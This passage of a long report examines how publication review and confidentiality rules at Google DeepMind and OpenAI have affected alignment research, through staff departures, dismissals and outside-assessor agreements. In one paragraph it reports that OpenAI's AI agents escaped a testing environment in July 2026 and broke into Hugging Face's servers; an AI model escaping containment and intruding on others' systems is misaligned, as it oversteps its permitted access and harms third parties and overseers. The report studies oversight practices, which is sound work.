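Nolan, Márquez and the other journalists who summarised the Financial Times report described no embargo on safety or theory papers. On 2 April 2025, the day after the report, DeepMind released a paper urging more planning for long-term AGI safety, which Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) covered. The paper is evidence against a general ban on safety research, but it is weak evidence about delay, because the release date does not establish when the authors finished it. It also presented Google as a responsible developer, which would appeal to a communications department.

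The reported criteria allow a rough guess about how Google DeepMind would treat other papers. They concern a paper's effects on competitors and on Google's reputation, so the same proof could pass or fail review depending on the system it describes.

| Theoretical work | Reported concern it might raise | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about an idealised debate and judge | None | Ordinary review |
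| A definition of what it means for an agent to accept correction | None | Ordinary review |
| A training procedure with a proof that models learn the intended behaviour | It could help competitors | Six-month embargo |
| A proof that an oversight method used on Gemini can fail | It exposes a weakness in Gemini | Long negotiation or refusal |
| A proof that a competitor's published safety plan can fail | It may seem hostile | Softer wording or refusal |

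The first two kinds of work probably make up most of alignment theory. They would still need several approvals, which would be most burdensome for short corrections and replies.

The rules most affect theory with a direct application. Suppose a DeepMind theorist proves that a popular way of supervising AI models rewards convincing mistakes. In the abstract, the proof is harmless to Google. If the theorist adds that Gemini's developers use the method, which is what other developers and regulators would most like to know, the paper becomes a statement about a Google product. The easiest way to get it published is to keep the theorem and remove the example, but readers may then not realise that the theorem applies to a system in use. A similar change in 2020 removed YouTube from the recommender paper.

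The training procedure is a harder case. A reviewer could reasonably call it strategic because it would advance capabilities as well as safety, but it would also be among the results that safety researchers most wanted to share and check. Six months is a long time to keep it from competitors who might train a less safe model without it.

Whether a paper counts as strategic depends largely on who decides. A specialist might see that a paper on debate contains nothing a competitor could use, while a reviewer from another field might notice only that it discusses training language models. The published accounts do not describe how DeepMind makes this decision or whether authors can appeal it. DeepMind could easily label more papers strategic as competition increases.

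### The 2026 reorganisation

Google changed the lab's leadership on 5 August 2026 and published the memos to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis (2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet. According to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers.

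None of the three executives mentioned publication rules in the passages that journalists quoted. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main concern was delivering the Gemini roadmap and that the laboratory must work with "absolute intention and velocity". In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), several engineers said that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy", but did not say whether that autonomy included decisions about what to publish.

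It is hard to predict how the change of leader will affect the rules. Hassabis built DeepMind's reputation for open science, but he was also in charge when it introduced the embargo. Kavukcuoglu may keep the rules, tighten them to protect Gemini, or relax them to attract researchers.

The Financial Times found in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors during the previous year, some to Gemini projects, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of research, said the strategy of pursuing one grand challenge per project "has evolved". Reassigning researchers can end a long project even if no reviewer refuses a paper.

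Figures on staff turnover suggest that DeepMind has become less attractive, though they do not show that the publication rules are the cause. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, calculated that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But five current and former employees blamed competitors' pay offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of the people who left in the latest year, 14% went to OpenAI, which also restricts publication. Zeki's published categories do not separate alignment theorists from other researchers.

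In November 2026, DeepMind employees objected to contractual limits on what they may say. Wilkins reports that they work in the London office, and the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that they are also under non-disclosure agreements.

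## Publication and confidentiality rules at OpenAI

In its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" in the future and to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". The Charter does not cover what staff may tell outsiders about unpublished work, which has been the subject of OpenAI's best-known disputes with its safety researchers.

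### The Charter and the GPT-4 report

The Charter's clause on publishing implied that alignment theory would become easier to share even as OpenAI restricted capabilities research. But the clause was a forecast with no procedure attached, and OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a paper counted as safety research. OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, and did not mention competitors. Ten months after releasing the Charter, OpenAI cited the clause when it withheld the larger versions of GPT-2.

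Competition became an official reason for withholding technical details in March 2023. In its technical report on GPT-4, then its most capable model, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also thought OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years.

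The GPT-4 report covered only that model and set no rule for other papers. Alongside it, OpenAI published a long "system card" describing the risks testers had found in GPT-4 and the steps OpenAI had taken against them. The testers included a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, the evaluation group at the centre of the 2026 dispute.

OpenAI therefore released safety findings about GPT-4 while withholding much of what outsiders would need to check or extend them. Suppose a university theorist proved that one way of rewarding a model encourages it to deceive its trainers. The theorist could learn from the GPT-4 report that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not the details that would determine whether the proof applied. A theorist at OpenAI might know those details but be unable to publish them. This hinders applied theory but hardly affects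 work on idealised agents or judges, which needs no facts about GPT-4.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI's contracts once limited what researchers could say even after they had left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose complaint about a "chilling effect" on publishing came up earlier, had left without signing, believing he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

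Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, some with Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff it was releasing them from their non-disparagement clauses, unless the company had made the same promise in return, and removing the clauses from its standard exit papers.

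The withdrawal did not affect ordinary confidentiality agreements, which still protected OpenAI's internal information. A confidentiality agreement might stop a former employee from describing an unpublished training method, while a non-disparagement clause could stop the same person from saying that OpenAI's published safety plan will fail, even if the argument rests entirely on public facts. Such criticism is a normal part of alignment theory, and leaving a company is the obvious way to regain the freedom to write it. Until May 2024, however, a theorist who signed the exit papers would have taken a legal risk by publishing it.

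Nobody has identified a theoretical paper that a former OpenAI employee withheld because of these clauses. Such a paper would be hard to find, because the agreement also prohibited signatories from explaining their silence.

The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They wanted companies to let staff raise risks with the public, regulators and independent experts, provided that staff protected trade secrets. The proposal would have covered a warning about a dangerous model, but it less clearly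 covered the everyday exchange of unfinished ideas, where a researcher wants to know whether an argument works.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 after he had sought that kind of feedback. The Information reported at the time that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

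He said that in 2023 he wrote a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures a company would need on the way to AGI, and shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He said he first checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had not thought this sensitive because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year goal in mid-2023. He said the company also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember whom he had sent it to.

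Aschenbrenner suspected that an earlier conflict was the real cause. He had written a separate memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and he gave it to the board after a major security incident. He said that human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, relays this account and Aschenbrenner's claim that investigators later questioned him about his views on safety, his activity when the board briefly removed Altman, and the Superalignment team's "loyalty" to the company. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI was treating the raising of concerns as a threat, though this conclusion depends on Aschenbrenner's testimony.

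An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the security concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security. In that reply, she did not discuss the brainstorming document or say which passage had broken the company's rules.

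The company could have a legitimate complaint under both accounts. An employee who shares an internal planning document without permission may break a confidentiality rule even if nothing in it is harmful, and a company can't easily let each author decide what is secret. But if other staff had been freely sharing similar documents, OpenAI either changed its practice or applied the rule selectively. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the document and knowing how managers had treated comparable cases.

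Of all the disputes at OpenAI, this one most resembles a theorist's ordinary work, because a member of an alignment team sent a rough document to a few trusted outsiders for feedback. The document was about corporate planning, and most theoretical drafts contain nothing about a company's timetable. But a draft's introduction might explain why the problem is urgent, and a sentence about when the author's team expects to need a solution would come close to the line that OpenAI reportedly objected to. A cautious theorist could delete that sentence or decide not to send the draft at all.

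### The dispute over economic research

Four people close to OpenAI's economic research told Wired, for an article published in December 2025, that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, such as job losses, and preferred to release favourable results. At least two members of the economic research team had left in the preceding months. One, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

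Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that Wired obtained. He did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but he argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it put the technology into the world, so it should "build the solutions" as well as raise the problems. A company spokesman said the team's work was rigorous and helped policymakers and the public see the benefits of AI and the disruptions it might cause. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired its first chief economist in 2024 and had widened the team's scope since then.

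Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gave a similar account when he left in October 2024. He said the company increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). But Wired's sources were anonymous, and the complaint and OpenAI's answer could both be accurate, since a team can grow while its managers become more selective about which results it publishes.

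This evidence concerns unwelcome findings rather than theory. An estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate is easy for journalists to understand and makes the company selling the AI look bad. A lemma about an idealised debater doesn't harm the company's reputation in this way. Impossibility results, which prove that some approach can never work, are more like the jobs estimate. A manager who took Kwon's principle literally would ask for a solution too, and an impossibility proof usually doesn't include one. Nobody has reported that OpenAI applied the principle to its alignment researchers.

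### The dismissals of autumn 2026

The dispute that began in October 2026 directly involved alignment researchers. It followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and let METR's staff and researchers from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records. Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. METR released a detailed report in late August.

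On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who co-led a programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI also said that its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the investigation.

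Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied being the source for an article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's newest models. They argued that they had no motive to leak because the article had undermined their own work. They had also heard rumours about the sharing of a board-level memo, but said that nobody at the company had ever put this allegation to them.

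On social media, each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) collected these statements. The table combines them with the letter.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's answer |
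|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply leaking intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

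Wang's case differs from the other two because it concerns an email account rather than research. She still warned remaining staff that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

The claim about removing sensitive details is Balesni's and concerns his separate effort to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. No company could negotiate such a commitment without talking to its rivals. According to Korbak and colleagues, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, consulted his managers, and coordinated with board members and senior executives who he understood supported the work. The letter defends Korbak's contact with METR differently, on the grounds that the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during it.

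OpenAI said the policies were clear. It told NPR that the three had broken them more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident in its comments to Fortune. OpenAI also showed NPR an internal memo in which a research leader, whom NPR did not name, wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the former employees' recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

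The two sides may be talking about different rules. OpenAI could have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled practice for an investigation in which outsiders were supposed to see such information. An employee might then break the general policy while doing what the investigation required. Alternatively, the company may have evidence of serious violations that it cannot publish without exposing the same information again, or it may have used a minor breach to remove people it found troublesome. The public record does not show which explanation is correct. Balesni invited OpenAI to raise any specific concerns with the three directly, and predicted that it would not.

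Balesni, like Aschenbrenner two years earlier, said he had removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it. Such editing gives an author little protection if the company decides afterwards what was sensitive or objects to the sharing itself. Even a strict rule would protect authors better if it named who could approve a draft and which outsiders could receive it.

The former employees urged OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They also wanted it to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". They feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see.

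None of the three was dismissed over theoretical work, and they mostly evaluated and monitored real models. The dismissals could still make theorists more cautious. Employees who do not know which conversations might get them dismissed will probably have fewer of them, and a theorist can give up an optional conversation about a proof more easily than an evaluator can give up contact with an auditor. For now, the main evidence of such caution is the account of the dismissed employees, who wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

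### New terms for outside assessors

OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November 2026 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work as "embedded assessors" of its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disclosure periods and discussions with employees.

The terms differ between the four groups. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations. Apollo planned to send six people for four months and publish two reports. Its conditions, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are the most informative about how OpenAI now handles information:

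- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
- Apollo may not publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

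Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these limits essential to the deal. The old exit agreements deliberately barred former staff from revealing that they had promised to keep quiet. The right to describe the limits addresses that problem, since readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to learn that something is missing.

OpenAI still restricted assessors' contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if Apollo's assessors are approached by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal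 Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since employees are not usually limited to speaking with approved colleagues. The worst fear in the October letter, that OpenAI would drop METR, did not come true. The fear of narrower access has more support, but the two arrangements are hard to compare because the earlier investigation was brief and concerned a single incident.

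The four assessments deal with trained models and the systems that monitor them. OpenAI has not announced a similar arrangement for a theorist who wants an outside mathematician to check an argument. Apollo's terms would suit that purpose poorly, because they are written for an outsider who wants to publish a finding about the company. A mathematician checking a proof needs to read it and reply to its author, and usually has nothing to report to the public.

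### The Alignment Research Blog

OpenAI's alignment staff can publish quickly on its Alignment Research Blog, which the company describes as "Informal updates from the OpenAI team". The front page lists short technical work alongside an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. The format would suit a theorist with a conjecture, a counterexample or an argument too short for a conference.

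The description on the alignment blog's front page doesn't cover who approves a post or how long approval takes. The former employee who spoke to Transformer said that the same policy, communications and legal reviewers handled blog posts and papers at OpenAI, but may not have been referring to the alignment blog in particular. Posts written in an informal style could still go through formal review. OpenAI could approve a note on a toy problem in an afternoon, or spend weeks reviewing a two-page post that criticises a method the company uses.

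Even with quick approval, the blog would come too late for some of the discussion that theory depends on, because researchers post an idea after deciding that it is good enough to carry the company's name. Aschenbrenner's document, by contrast, was a brainstorm that he wanted three people to criticise. Whether a theorist at OpenAI can have that kind of conversation still depends on the confidentiality rules. The researchers who were dismissed in 2026 had asked the company to spell those rules out.

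## What researchers say the rules did to their work

A few researchers have described, under their own names, how publication review at Google DeepMind and OpenAI affected their work. They are best placed to know whether a reviewer delayed a paper or a refusal to approve one made someone leave, but they have employers, reputations and new projects to protect.

### A security researcher who forced papers through

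In his March 2025 resignation letter, Carlini called the merger of Google Brain with DeepMind the most important change since he joined in 2018. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that authors should write papers for other scientists, without publicity or lawyerly hedging. He said that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs and that approval became harder to get as a result.

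The letter is direct evidence that the rules led a researcher to leave. It also supports the claim that the rules slowed work, though it gives no dates or waiting times. The researcher's objection to hedging suggests that reviewers wanted different wording, but he gives no example.

He warned readers that from outside he might seem to have been "publishing just fine". A researcher's list of papers can look normal even when each one takes more effort to get approved. The list also omits papers that colleagues gave up on publishing.

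Carlini gave his Google colleagues a fuller account, with suggestions for improving the process, but saw no compelling public interest in publishing his specific complaints. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the reviewers had a good reason to object to a particular paper. He was also joining Anthropic, a competitor that might welcome criticism of Google, though he had other choices, including a new security non-profit with several potential funders. Those choices left him with less to lose by speaking than most of his colleagues had, and he acknowledged that few people could afford to leave a good job over a complaint like his.

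According to Carlini, Anthropic does not publish its work on training the best models and designing products, but it does publish its safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. If so, commercial competition alone does not force a company to restrict safety papers. He based this on more than 20 hours of conversations with staff, from the co-founders to junior researchers, before he had worked there. He said that he had received "special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He committed to only a year and advised readers never to trust a company completely. His account shows what Anthropic promised a researcher it wanted to hire, which may be more than it offers an ordinary author.

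### A policy researcher who helped write the rules

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years and led its policy research. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he says he helped write several versions of the company's publication policies. He had not always agreed with its approach to review, but he thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits. For his own work, though, he says "the constraints have become too much".

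He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people now reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. This could happen without much change to the written policy, because reviewers at a famous company have more to worry about and may raise more objections under the same rule.

Brundage's account supports two of the effects, because he could not cover some topics and the limits contributed to his departure. He said he also left because he lacked time for research, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most. Even if OpenAI had approved all his papers immediately, he would still have been writing about AI regulation as an employee of a company that governments might regulate.

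Alignment theory rarely has this problem, because readers are unlikely to mistake a theorem for the company's position on regulation. Brundage thought policy research benefits from being done outside a company more often than safety and security research does. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to do safety work.

He had a reason to stress the limits of working for a company, because he was about to start or join a non-profit whose credibility would depend on its independence. But he also hoped to publish another paper with OpenAI, which gave him a reason to be polite.

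### The head of a safety team on delay

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disputed the claim that bureaucracy stifled productivity there while recruiting for his team in early 2025. He conceded that it sometimes tried to block things "for silly reasons" and caused significant delays. But he said that individual researchers seldom faced such blocks, and that the team escalated important cases until it got the right decision. He thought the team lost little output because people could work on other projects while they waited.

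Shah was discussing bureaucracy in general, which includes more than publication review. He also wanted people to apply, and he joked about his own bias. His concessions are more persuasive than his reassurance because a manager trying to attract researchers gains nothing by admitting to silly obstacles and long delays.

Carlini's letter appeared within weeks of these remarks, and he and Shah may have been describing much the same process. Both say a determined researcher can overcome an objection. Shah calls this escalation and treats it as a normal part of the job, while Carlini says he had to push on "regardless of what the rules say". They differ most over the company's leaders. Escalation works if senior people usually overrule bad objections, but Carlini thought the senior people were the source of the problem. Their fields may explain part of the difference, since Carlini's papers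 can describe attacks on real products. Shah is also senior enough to be listened to, which a new member of his team may not be.

His argument about delay applies better to experimental teams than to theorists. If ten researchers each run two projects, a two-month wait for approval makes their papers late but doesn't reduce the number they write. A theorist often can't take the next step until somebody has criticised the last one. If a proof needs four rounds of outside criticism and the company takes a month to clear each draft, the proof will be finished four months late, even if the theorist works on something else while waiting.

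There is a little evidence about how long approval took for one safety document. In the same recruiting material, Shah said the team was already using an internal draft of a roadmap for AGI safety, which he hoped to publish by the end of 2025. The long AGI safety paper DeepMind released on 2 April was probably this roadmap. If so, it came out well ahead of schedule, though the draft may have been waiting for some time before February.

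Shah discussed publishing again in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. The interviewer never asked him directly about paper approval, and he did not complain about it. He said he wanted to keep publishing papers "where we can", and gave several reasons why details stay private. Information about chemical or biological weapons can be hazardous. A test of a model's dangerous abilities may also be reliable enough for an internal decision long before it is stable enough for a paper. His team, for example, left detailed results of one cybersecurity test out of a safety report because it expected to change the test. Outsiders could easily blame a reviewer for this kind of delay, which comes from unfinished work.

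Shah also called Google "paranoid" about its public statements. He meant this partly as praise, because he thought the company's caution made its promises easier to trust than those of its rivals. The same caution might make it harder for researchers to publish tentative arguments.

The interview contains one example close to theory. Shah expected his team to publish, before the episode came out, a way to calculate how many steps of reasoning an AI model's design allows it to carry out without writing anything down. The calculation rests on a definition, and researchers can apply it without running an experiment, so it resembles alignment theory more than most company work does. Shah mentioned its release as an ordinary matter, which suggests that reviewers do not routinely obstruct such papers, although he may have picked an easy example.

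He also told 80,000 Hours that over the previous year or two the team had needed more people who would put an obvious safety measure into practice, rather than people who wanted to find the ideal method and write "a cool research paper" about it. He said companies were unlikely to use outside theory that only improved understanding of a problem, though he thought such research was worth doing. A team that hires for implementation will produce less theory even if the company approves every paper immediately.

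Shah also attributed outsiders' neglect of his team's papers to the team's location. It has historically been based in London, and he thought ideas spread largely by word of mouth, most actively around San Francisco. Even a paper that has been public from the start may therefore get little follow-on research.

### The inventor of debate on narrow research

Geoffrey Irving, who led the original work on debate, worked at OpenAI and then DeepMind before leaving in December 2023 to join what became the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he writes that safety research inside companies tends to fall within "a fairly narrow space of available strategies", which he attributes to comparative advantage, cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink".

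Irving uses the term comparative advantage to mean that company researchers concentrate on what only they can do, such as training at full scale or examining every part of the most capable models. They can then easily conclude that this research matters most. Irving says he made this mistake himself. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical safety work he would have wanted to do belonged inside a company. He now calls this "a bad take" and thinks there is far more room for independent research than he had assumed.

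On Irving's account, most of the loss occurs when researchers choose a topic, and he does not name publication review as a cause. The two explanations lead to different remedies. Suppose a company's staff once published ten theoretical papers a year and now publish two. Looser rules would bring back the other eight if reviewers are blocking them, but would change nothing if the staff have stopped starting such projects. The missing work would then have to come from organisations whose researchers still start them.

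Review may have done harm even though Irving does not mention it. He was explaining why independent organisations are worthwhile, so he had no need to list obstacles inside companies. Publication rules might also have shaped the culture he describes. Researchers who expect refusals may avoid certain topics, and after a few years newcomers may regard those topics as uninteresting. Irving does not make this connection, but the former OpenAI employee who told Transformer that possible refusals affected people's choice of projects gives it some support.

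He is planning a non-profit alignment organisation, so he benefits if readers believe that companies neglect promising research. He did not complain about secrecy, though such a complaint would have benefited him just as much.

Irving had another reason for discomfort with company work. In *What just happened?* (2026), the former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo quotes Irving's earlier explanation of why he joined the government institute. Irving hoped that the benefits of technical safety work in companies outweighed the risk of speeding up AI, and he thought the arguments for this were often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Stricter limits on publication would not add to that worry, and might relieve it by keeping useful methods from competitors.

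### Theorists who left for other reasons

Paul Christiano, another main figure in alignment theory, led OpenAI's alignment team before leaving to work at the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on a forum in spring 2021, he says that he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it for "a variety of reasons". He would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team.

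Christiano's departure is the clearest case of a theorist leaving a company to do theory. It happened about a year before the companies, according to Transformer, began to tighten their publication rules. Christiano did not list his reasons, so publication might have been among them, but his departure shows that theorists could leave to do theory even without the later restrictions.

He did mention that many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had left, which made it less useful to stay and more useful to talk to people outside. This bears on secrecy indirectly. Confidentiality hinders theorists little while their best critics are colleagues, but it hinders them more as those colleagues leave, so a company can become a worse place for theory even if its rules stay the same.

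Christiano stayed at OpenAI as long as he did largely to establish a team that would apply the best available methods to the company's most advanced models. After leaving, he still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do this work, so he had little reason to exaggerate his complaints and perhaps some reason to play them down.

In the same discussion, which took place after he had left OpenAI, he admitted to "a big gap" between the ideas he had written up and the ones he wanted to. Some of the unwritten ideas may have dated from his time there, but those he listed were mostly broad views and intuitions that he had not yet formulated clearly. He thought that researchers at MIRI had many unwritten ideas too. Theorists leave much of their thinking unpublished even when no company restricts what they publish.

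Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked on its technical safety team, then moved to OpenAI in 2021 to work on AI governance. When he resigned in November 2024, he told colleagues there was "no single main driver", DatacenterDynamics reported. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes him as saying that unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. He also found it increasingly difficult to contribute to making AGI go well.

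Ngo's longer essay, published almost two years later, describes researchers censoring themselves and discouraging criticism by others, without any formal review. He writes that alignment researchers were extremely afraid of criticising powerful people in public. He remembers voting down a forum post that criticised the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. He is now horrified by this. He also could not find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and says that he and most other alignment researchers at the company did no better.

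Around 2018, theoretical proposals for scalable oversight included debate and Christiano's "iterated amplification", which would combine many AI systems trained to imitate people into a more capable one. Ngo thinks the theory soon lost its connection to the engineering its inventors did, which was mostly training language models with human feedback. For example, Christiano's theoretical case relied heavily on imitation being safe, but the resulting papers added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and says neither got very far.

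Those two attempts could be important evidence about theory inside a company, but Ngo does not identify them or explain why they stopped. Across the field, he blames people's desire for influence, money and prestige, and their willingness to accept arguments that suited them. His main complaint is nearly the opposite of Carlini's. He thinks safety researchers at the companies did too much to advance AI in the name of alignment, and he praises people outside the companies who kept capability ideas private.

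Ngo's essay is a good source on his own fears but a weaker one on other people's motives, because he is arguing for a different kind of research and applies his thesis to almost everyone. Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, wrote that Dario Amodei, then at the company, was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He retracted the claim after seeing further evidence.

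A member of ACS, a research group that studies how agents can combine into larger ones, replied to his essay with a case from outside the companies. In early 2023 the group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. It kept these ideas private because they would advance capabilities, and continued working on theory. The member says that the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and that researchers get almost no credit for what they choose not to publish. Keeping people in theoretical work is evidently hard even without corporate review.

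### What current staff can say

Researchers who stay at AI companies need clearance for interviews as well as papers. In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how large companies handle the media. Staff receive permission to give interviews if the company trusts them not to say anything that would make a damaging headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. Giving an interview without permission is much more serious than writing a provocative social media post. The researcher tried to say only true things, phrased sensitive points carefully, and avoided subjects on which the limits left nothing worthwhile to say. The researcher acknowledged that some listeners might draw the wrong conclusions from this, but considered influence inside the company worth that risk.

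Because of these habits, a lack of complaints in a podcast interview like Shah's is weak evidence that researchers have none. Listeners cannot tell whether a company has asked for changes to a particular episode, and an employee who criticizes the approval process, unlike one who praises it, might not get permission for the next interview.

Staff sometimes disagree with their employers in public. In 2025 an Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities called the world's approach to AI development reckless and favoured a global moratorium. An OpenAI employee who opposed such a ban defended a colleague's right to argue for one. At Google, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, used an internal discussion channel to urge resistance to the Pentagon's demands on AI companies, and more than 125 people reacted to one message with a heart. He also persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's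 chief scientist, to sign a public court brief supporting Anthropic. But Turner understood that Google disapproved of people organising directly through its large channels.

All of them were expressing opinions, which a company can tolerate more easily than the release of research. A researcher can call for a moratorium without revealing anything confidential, but an unfinished proof may belong to the company.

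According to turntrout, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could warn about AI without considering the effect on the company. His resignation supports the claim that corporate ties can drive people out, but it was about public warnings, not publication review of scientific papers.

### Who is missing from the testimony

People who feel strongly about publication rules are more likely to leave over them and to explain why. Suppose 10 out of 100 researchers consider review a serious obstacle. If five of them resign and publish letters about it, and three of the other 90 publish letters about something else, then five of the eight letters will be about review. Someone who reads only the letters might conclude that the rules troubled most of the 100 researchers.

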